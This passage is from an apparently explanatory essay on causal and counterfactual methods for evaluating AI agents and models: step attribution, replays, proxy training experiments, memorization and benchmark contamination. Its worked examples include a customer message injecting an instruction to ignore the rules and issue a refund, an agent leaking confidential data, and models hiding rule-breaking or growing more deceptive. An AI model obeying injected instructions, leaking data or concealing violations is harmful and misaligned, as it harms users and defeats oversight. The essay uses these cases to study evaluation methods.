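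These results show that the method preserves the chosen category, which it does by design, but not that its counterfactuals are right. A person who hides from a bear reveals something about their character, but a language model's tendency towards caution is already in the probabilities its weights produce, and one random choice doesn't change them. The method has to assume that whatever determined the choice in the woods would also have been present in the jungle. That assumption may suit a simulation in which the model plays a person, but it is harder to defend as a claim about what a particular run of the software would have done.

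The answer also depends on the categories. If the evaluator had sorted actions into moving and staying still, hiding from the bear would have made a different set of actions more likely in the jungle. When a language model chose the categories for the Reddit test, the most likely category changed in 27% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 41% for Llama. These rates were still lower than with the token-level method (54% and 67%). Evaluators should fix the categories before looking at the results and report whether other reasonable categories give the same answer.

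### Finding the step that caused a failure

After a failed run, developers often ask which step caused the failure. The simplest approach is to give a language model the transcript and ask it, but this doesn't work well. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that accuracy on this benchmark averages about 15% for transcripts of ten steps, where a random guess would be right 10% of the time, and falls to almost zero near 100 steps.

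Wang and colleagues look for the "decisive error", the earliest action whose correction would have reversed the failure. This is a counterfactual claim, but they don't rerun the agents to test it. Instead, a language model corrects the steps up to a given point, leaves the later steps unchanged, and predicts the outcome. This improved accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. However, the later steps were reactions to the error, so the agents would probably have written something else after the correction.

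Shah's method reruns the agent instead. It restores the exact state before a step, makes one change and lets the agent continue from there many times. The change can be a new sample of the agent's action, a forced action, a different tool result, an edited history or a different model. The tools have to be simulated, because real ones could repeat actions such as issuing a refund on every run. Hosted models can also give different outputs for identical calls, so the software reports how often a replayed action matches the original.

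In Shah's example, a customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose it decides to refund 40% of the time when it reads this message, and everything afterwards follows from that decision:

| Step | Refund rate after redrawing the step | Refund rate with the original action kept | Refund rate with a different action |
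|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 100% | no alternative occurs |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In every column, the agent redraws all later choices. Shah compares the first column with the observed run, which ended in a refund. The lookup had no influence, but it shows the same 60-point drop as the decision because redrawing the lookup also redraws the decision. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the decision.

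This rule can give a different answer as the number of reruns grows. Suppose that in 3% of reruns the agent reverses its decision just before issuing the refund. An evaluator following the rule would probably miss this with 20 reruns and blame the decision, but with 2,000 she would detect it and blame the act of issuing the refund. Comparing the last two columns avoids the problem because both include the same chance variation in later steps. The difference is zero for the lookup and 100 points for the decision.

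Neither comparison shows how much each step contributed when two steps cause a failure together. Suppose an agent leaks data only if it opens a confidential file and later pastes the contents into a public message, and each happens 30% of the time when redrawn. If both original actions are kept, the leak is certain. Redrawing either one alone lowers its probability to 30%, and redrawing both lowers it to 9%. The two separate effects of 70 percentage points add up to 140, but the combined effect is only 91.

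Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, average each step's contribution over every order of restoring the original actions. Restoring either action first adds 21 points (from 9% to 30%), and then restoring the other adds 70 (from 30% to 100%). Each step comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 45.5 points. In a synthetic test with this structure, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps and almost nothing for an irrelevant third step.

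### How much replays can tell about single steps

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, applied this kind of replay to every turn of 50 runs in ALFWorld, a text environment for household tasks. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each turn, Zhang replayed the original action and four different actions sampled from the same model, each at least three times. The effect of a turn is the success rate with the original action minus the average success rate with the alternatives.

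Zhang could not test 13.1% of Qwen's 2,034 turns because 300 draws did not produce four different valid actions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share was 26.8%. This is a failure of overlap, since the model almost always takes the same action at these turns. Among the turns Zhang could test, the effect was nonzero in 30.5% of 1,768 for Qwen and 38.3% of 792 for Llama.

A step can have an effect even when its estimate is zero. Most zeros came from turns where every replay failed, and three replays of the original action would all fail 5% of the time even if its true success rate were 63%. A nonzero estimate can also arise by chance, because Zhang counted any difference. If every replay had a 2% chance of success whatever the agent did, 15 replays would include at least one success 26% of the time, and in those cases the estimate would almost never be exactly zero.

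In a later version of the paper, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for only 24 of the 1,768 turns. Zhang replayed 172 of the turns again in two independent batches, with 16 replays of each action per batch. Strict intervals excluded zero for one turn in the first batch and three in the second. The two batches' estimates had a correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of only 0.33, which suggests that they agreed on a few large effects but not on the order of the rest. The share of turns that mattered is therefore still unknown, since the 30.5% only counts turns where the replays happened to differ.

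Developers also train agents with scores meant to measure how much each step contributed. The original version of the paper concludes that none of these scores identifies the important steps better than chance. The later version uses a different test on the same runs and finds a weak association for scores from a judge model (a median rank correlation of 0.11), but none for scores based on the probability the model assigns to its own action given the outcome. Noise in the replays would weaken the correlation even for a perfect score, so these results can't show that the scores are useless.

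Zhang's recovery test is more informative because it uses separate replays to choose an action and to evaluate it. In each of 30 failed runs, Zhang took the turn where the model had been least confident and replaced its action with the alternative that had done best in a first batch of replays. In a second batch, the replacement succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than the original action replayed at the same turn. But it succeeded only 3.3 points more often than the same procedure at a randomly chosen turn, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so the test doesn't establish that low confidence is a good guide to which action to change.

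An evaluator can get clearer answers by testing fewer steps. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60% at one step, she needs about 95 replays with the original action and 95 with an alternative. Testing every step of a 50-step run this way takes about 9,500 replays. Testing only the two or three steps she suspects in advance is practical in a simulated environment.

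### Several agents as one unit

When several agents interact, changing one agent's action alters what the others see. Matched comparisons have to rule out this kind of interference between cases. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the whole group, or the whole sequence of interactions, as one experimental unit. Both conditions start from the same environment seed, but this matches only the initial randomness, so the agents' later choices still vary by chance.

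They use an invented example to show why measuring each agent's behavior separately isn't enough. Two participants each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again. The first always repeats their choice. The second does too in the control condition, but in the treatment condition the second sees the first's choice before choosing again. If the participants are people who copy what they see, the treatment raises the rate of matching choices from 50% to 100%. If they are models that do the opposite of what they see, it lowers the rate from 50% to 0%. Yet every participant chooses 1 half the time in both rounds and both conditions, so an evaluator who compared only those individual rates would find no effect and no difference between people and models.

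Counting agents as separate cases also makes a result look more precise than it is. Suppose 20 groups of ten agents face a choice, and half of the 200 agents act unsafely. If the agents chose independently, the standard error of that rate would be 3.5 percentage points. But if every agent in a group copies the first one to act, there are only 20 independent choices, and the standard error is 11 points.

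To test whether one agent's message caused a group to fail, an evaluator has to restore the state of every agent and the shared environment, change the message, and rerun the whole group. Each rerun counts as one observation, however many agents take part.

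## Claims about what different training would have done

Rerunning an agent can show what a model would have done with another prompt or tool reply, but not what it would have done after different training. Suppose the developer of the Tokyo agent says that the agent would have refused to book the flight if its training data had included more examples of refusals. That claim is about a model that can't be run because nobody has trained it.

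König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, describe the experiment that would test such a claim, which is to train the same model with and without the change and compare the two. They call everything the developer controls in training, such as the architecture, the data and the random seeds, the training recipe, ψ. The effect of a change a on an outcome y is

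τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ∅ means leaving the recipe as it is. For instance, a could be the addition of mathematical texts to the data, and y the model's score on a reasoning benchmark. This is the average effect again, with training runs as the cases.

### The ideal experiment

Changing only one thing about a training run requires care, even with unlimited money. Language models usually train on documents joined end to end and cut into sequences of a fixed length, so removing one document moves every later document forward and changes where the cuts fall. Replacing the document with another of equal length would avoid this shift. According to *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, giving two models the same data in the same order requires the same shuffling seed, tokenizer and maximum sequence length. Fully identical training also requires the same number of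 sequences in each update.

A single pair of runs is also weak evidence. Suppose benchmark scores from runs of the same recipe with different seeds have a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a two-point gap could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of one point, the developer needs about 16 runs with the change and 16 without it. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized processors, and developers often can afford only one run.

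Averaging over seeds also changes the claim. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that it gives an effect for an architecture rather than for one particular model. To find out why the deployed model behaves as it does, a developer would have to repeat that model's training run with its original seeds and one change.

König and colleagues examine several cheaper substitutes and ask which kind of validity each one puts at risk. A result has internal validity if it reflects a real causal effect, external validity if the effect carries over to the model in question, and construct validity if the experiment changed and measured what the claim is about. (Statistical validity, the remaining kind, mostly requires enough data.)

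| Substitute | What has to be true | Validity most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train smaller models | The effect is the same at full size, or changes predictably with size | External |
| Fine-tune a finished model instead of pretraining a new one | Training on the data at the end has the same effect as mixing it in from the start | Construct |
| Compare public models | Models with and without the feature would otherwise have done equally well | Internal |
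| Compare documents within one training run | Trained and untrained documents would otherwise have changed alike, and training on one doesn't affect another | Internal |

### Smaller models

A proxy model follows the original training recipe with far less computing power, often hundreds or thousands of times less. Because the researcher decides which small models get the change, a difference between them reflects a real effect on small models, but the effect on the original model may differ.

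Some effects change regularly with model size, so researchers can extrapolate them to larger models. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, usually has to be lower for larger models. Suppose the best rate is 0.004 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.002 for one with a billion. If the best rate keeps halving with every tenfold increase in parameters, it is 0.001 for a model with ten billion. A researcher who copied the smallest model's rate to the largest would set it four times too high.

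König and colleagues cite researchers at DeepSeek who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models that used a thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions work best for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and are less reliable for benchmark scores.

Predictions from small training runs also tend to fail when another part of the training setup changes. Several studies found that a scaling law fitted to one mix of training data didn't hold for another. König and colleagues cite *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) as finding that experiments on small models can rank datasets wrongly, because the ranking can flip when other training settings change.

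Extrapolating from small models to large ones is hardest for behavior that only large models show. If no small model can use tools well enough to break a rule and hide it, removing some documents from the training data will appear to have no effect on hidden rule-breaking in small models, whatever its effect on a large model. Training more small models can't fix this. König and colleagues write that only experiments at a larger scale can confirm that an effect carries over, but proxy models were supposed to make those experiments unnecessary.

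### Fine-tuning in place of pretraining

Researchers can avoid the problem of size by using the full model and making a change that takes less compute than repeating pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model typically sees each document once among billions of others. To find out how particular documents affected a model, researchers often fine-tune the finished model on them, usually for several passes. König and colleagues call this a proxy treatment.

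Their example of a failure comes from privacy research on how easily an attacker could tell that a model has trained on someone's data. A model retains strong traces of data it sees several times at the end of training, but it usually forgets much of what it saw only once, early in pretraining. Fine-tuning experiments therefore tend to overestimate the privacy risk. A developer who relied on them might accept a worse model in exchange for unnecessary protection.

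The same problem affects claims about behavior. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on a thousand stories about deceptive AI systems, and the model becomes more deceptive. She has shown that the stories can have this effect when the model trains on them last and on little else. The same stories spread thinly through pretraining may have had no effect, or a different one. She could come closer to the original conditions by continuing pretraining from an intermediate checkpoint, once with the stories in the data and once without them. The model would then see them among other documents, though still later than it might have in the original run.

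### Comparing public models

Comparing existing models is the cheapest option because it requires no new training. Each model is one case, with its recipe as the features and its benchmark scores as the outcomes. Suppose models with a newer architecture score higher than older ones trained with the same computing power. The architecture may explain the difference, but newer models also differ from older ones in other ways.

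König and colleagues name calendar time as a prominent confounder. Over time, developers adopt new architectures and also train on more data that resembles the benchmarks. They can do this without copying any test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps those that make up the top 10% of tokens. Other developers add questions and answers to the pretraining data, or test several data mixes and choose the one that does best on benchmarks.

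Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare models at equal computing power, they fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the amount of computing power below which models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, r is the accuracy of guessing, and ε is noise. The coefficient θ is the average advantage of the newer models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data and estimated θ again. As a check, they also compared fine-tuned copies of the older models with the originals.

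| Gap in accuracy, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models minus older models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after fine-tuning all models on the same data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with fine-tuning minus older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after fine-tuning both groups further | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' advantage nearly disappeared once every model had received task-related training. The third row shows that such training alone can produce a gap about as large as the one originally observed.

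Another of their tests used two more question sets, ARC and HellaSwag. When they scored each model by which answer text it gave the highest probability, newer and older models did about equally well. When they listed the options and had the model pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models probably led because they were better at multiple-choice tests, not because they had more knowledge. This is also evidence against leaked test questions as the main explanation, since memorized answers should have helped in both formats.

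The case is weaker for GSM8K, which isn't a multiple-choice test. For that benchmark, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which may have taught the older models some mathematics as well as the format. If so, the newer models could have had a real advantage that the fine-tuning erased. König and colleagues similarly argue that fine-tuning every model first changes the question from what pretraining achieved to how well a model adapts to the task.

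The adjustment also depends on the data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on a thousand examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. They propose reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself instead. The model first trains on one question with a known answer, then on the remaining questions without their answers. In this second step, it earns a reward when its answer agrees with the majority of its attempts.

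Wang and Heckel used this method to compare a base model for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In published results, those versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel applied their method to all the models, the gap almost vanished, though a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers kept a lead. They infer that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task.

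That inference goes further than the experiment supports. Wang and Heckel's adjustment is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, similar to the training several of the improved versions had received. The base model may have caught up because it got similar training, and the original gains could still be real. Wang and Heckel did show that accuracy was nearly as high on questions they had held back, so the base model hadn't just learned particular questions, but it could have learned to reason better about problems of that kind.

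Public scores are also weak evidence for causal claims in other ways. Some companies test many private versions of a model on a leaderboard and publish only the best score. If ten versions are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best will look about 1.5 points better than it is, which also makes the company's training recipe look better. Combining model families to get a larger sample can also hide differences between them. If a change adds four points in one family and takes away two in another, the average is a one-point gain, which is not the effect in either family.

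### Comparing documents within one run

Some questions don't need a second model, because a single training run contains many cases. Lesci and colleagues study memorization, which they define as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. The treated cases are documents from the training data, and the controls are documents that the developer held back. In this example, the loss is measured before and after the model trains on one batch:

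| Average loss | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the batch | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Untrained documents | 3.1 | 2.8 | −0.3 |

Looking only at the trained documents would give an effect of −0.6. But the model was improving at predicting text in general, and its loss fell by 0.3 even on documents it had never seen. Comparing only the final losses would give −0.4, which is also misleading because the trained documents were already 0.1 easier. Difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, subtracts one change from the other:

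(2.4 − 3.0) − (2.8 − 3.1) = −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3

If the loss uses natural logarithms, a reduction of 0.3 means that training on these documents multiplied the probability the model gives to the correct next token by a geometric average of about 1.35.

The method requires parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the average loss of both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups don't have to be equally difficult. Under this assumption, the trained documents would have ended at a loss of 2.7 without the batch. If their loss would have fallen by 0.4 instead, perhaps because they were more like the rest of the data, the effect is only −0.2. An evaluator with earlier saved versions of the model can check whether the two groups' losses moved in parallel before the batch. If they did, that supports the assumption but can't prove that the pattern would have continued.

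Lesci and colleagues also assume that a document has no effect before the model trains on it. An earlier copy of the document could violate this assumption, because the model might already have memorized the text. They therefore used models trained on deduplicated data.

These were the Pythia models, eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their developers published the training data in order, along with many intermediate versions of each model. Lesci and colleagues followed about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones through 96 versions. They used the log-likelihood instead of the loss, so memorization appears as a positive number. Larger models memorized more and forgot less, while the smallest showed no lasting memorization. At the end of the first pass through the data, the models remembered the most recent batches best. The pattern in the 410-million-parameter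 model also predicted the largest model's pattern well, so a smaller model again worked as a proxy for a larger one.

The result is an average over a batch, so it doesn't show how well the model memorized any one document. The effect also depends on whether we imagine removing one document or the whole batch, because all documents train the same weights, and training on one can affect how well the model predicts another. Suppose that 0.05 of the improvement on untrained documents came from learning from the batch. Without the whole batch, both groups would have improved by only 0.25, so the batch's effect on its own documents is −0.35. For removing a single document, −0.3 is still about right, because the others in the batch would still have helped the model to predict it. The claim that a model could not have continued a publisher's books without training on them is about removing many documents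 at once, so the average for single documents may understate the effect.

König and colleagues write that researchers have found good ways to make the compared groups alike but have paid little attention to interference in these designs. One study examined how a model's predictions change when a piece of a word gets its own token. It compared pieces that just made it into the vocabulary with pieces that just missed, since the exact cut-off is arbitrary.

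A developer who controls the training run can assign documents at random. Privacy researchers make up texts called canaries and flip a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data. Someone then uses the finished model to guess which ones were included. If the model reveals nothing about this, the guesser will get about 50 out of 100 right, and the chance of getting 65 or more is only about 0.2%. The coin flips rule out confounding but not interference between the canaries. Inserting many canaries can also reduce the model's accuracy, and König and colleagues cite a loss of up to 5%.

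### Estimating the effect of one document

Influence functions estimate how a model's parameters would change if one example had not been in the training data, without training it again. For a training set of N examples, the estimate is

θ₋ₓ ≈ θ + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, x)

θ is the model's parameters, and θ₋ₓ is what they would be after training without example x. The gradient ∇L(θ, x) shows how the loss on x changes as the parameters change, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the average loss over all the data. The formula calculates how the parameters would change if x counted slightly less, then extrapolates linearly to the case where x doesn't count at all.

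The formula's estimate can differ from the result of retraining, even for a model with one parameter. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². Training sets θ to the mean, 4. To estimate the effect of removing the 10, we divide the gradient of its loss, 4 − 10 = −6, by the curvature, 1, and by the number of data points, 4. Adding the result to θ gives 4 − 6/4 = 2.5, while retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. With a thousand numbers instead of four, the estimated shift would be within about 0.1% of the true one.

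The influence-function estimate is good for simple models with plenty of data because their loss has one lowest point and training reaches it. Lesci and colleagues note that language models typically satisfy none of the formula's assumptions. Their loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The formula also starts from the finished model, so it doesn't account for how an early document changed all later updates. An evaluator can use influence functions to choose which documents to test, but she needs to actually retrain a model, probably a smaller one, to support a claim about what would have happened without them.

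### Contamination and its effect on scores

Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Evaluators often make the counterfactual claim that a contaminated model would have scored lower if it hadn't seen the test.

Most checks look for overlap between the training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings. Such a check can reveal that a model was trained on a test question, but not whether this changed the model's answer. The model might have solved the question without that training, or the training might have had no lasting effect.

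A model may score higher on benchmark questions flagged as appearing in its training data because easy questions appear on more websites, and not because of contamination. Suppose it gets 80% of the flagged questions right and 65% of the others. An evaluator could add a control model that its developer finished before the benchmark existed. If the older model gets 60% of the flagged questions right and 50% of the others, difference-in-differences subtracts its 10-point gap from the newer model's 15-point gap and attributes the remaining 5 points to contamination. This assumes that the newer model's gap would also have been 10 points without contamination.

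In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) avoids this assumption by choosing which questions each model sees. The benchmark has 2,048 families of invented tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task shows a unique key and four possible values, and a private list determines which value belongs to the key. The task doesn't reveal the answer, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, with about a 25% chance of being right. For every family, Singh ran all four versions of the program and confirmed that exactly one passed every hidden test.

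For each combination of model and programming language, Singh then trained two adapters (small sets of additional weights), A on the answers for half of the families and B on the answers for the other half. Each family has a matched pair of results, one from the adapter trained on its answer and one from the adapter that wasn't. Averaging the differences across the two halves cancels out any general difference between the adapters. If A is two points better at everything and exposure adds five points, A leads by seven points on its own half and B by three on the other, which averages to five.

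| Model and language | Accuracy, not exposed | Accuracy, exposed | Effect in points | Effect after rewording | Effect after renaming data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

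All twelve 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The design gives good evidence that exposure raised the scores, because the same tasks serve as treated and control cases and being more capable doesn't let a model work out the answers.

The persistence after rewording is less surprising because the reworded tasks kept the same key and the same correct answer, and the adapters had learned to connect the two. The models could still use the key when the text around it changed, but this doesn't show that a model which has memorized the answer to an ordinary mathematics problem will recognize the problem in other words, without a unique key to identify it.

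The sizes of the effects also depend on Singh's settings. Singh trained each adapter on every answer in its half 64 times, 32 in each of two formats. During testing, Singh ran the adapters at 28% to 44% of their full strength, with a different strength for each row of the table, and used a much higher temperature for Gemma on SQL. The effect for Gemma on SQL is over three times that for Mistral, but these settings could account for some of the difference, so it isn't clear evidence that Gemma is more sensitive to contamination.

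Singh says that the experiment measures the effect of controlled exposure after pretraining, not the average effect of encountering test questions on the web. Fine-tuning on repeated records is a proxy treatment, with the same weakness as in the privacy experiments. Each adapter was also trained only once, with the same seed, so the confidence intervals cover variation between task families but not between training runs. Another seed could give noticeably different effects. Because each adapter was trained on all the answers in its half together, the measured effect is that of the whole set, and learning one answer alone might have a larger or smaller effect.

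An evaluator also can't subtract 3 to 11 points from the score of a model she suspects of contamination. Without exposure, a model can only guess on LeakScale's tasks, so exposure has a lot of room to help. In the largest case, it raised accuracy by about 14% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. If exposure corrected the same share of errors on a benchmark where a model already gets 80% right, it would add about three points. To estimate the effect on an ordinary benchmark, researchers have to put its questions into some training runs and leave them out of others. Singh cites a study by Schaeffer and colleagues that did this for mathematics problems and found that the effect depended on the number of copies of the test in the training data, the size of the model and the stage of training.
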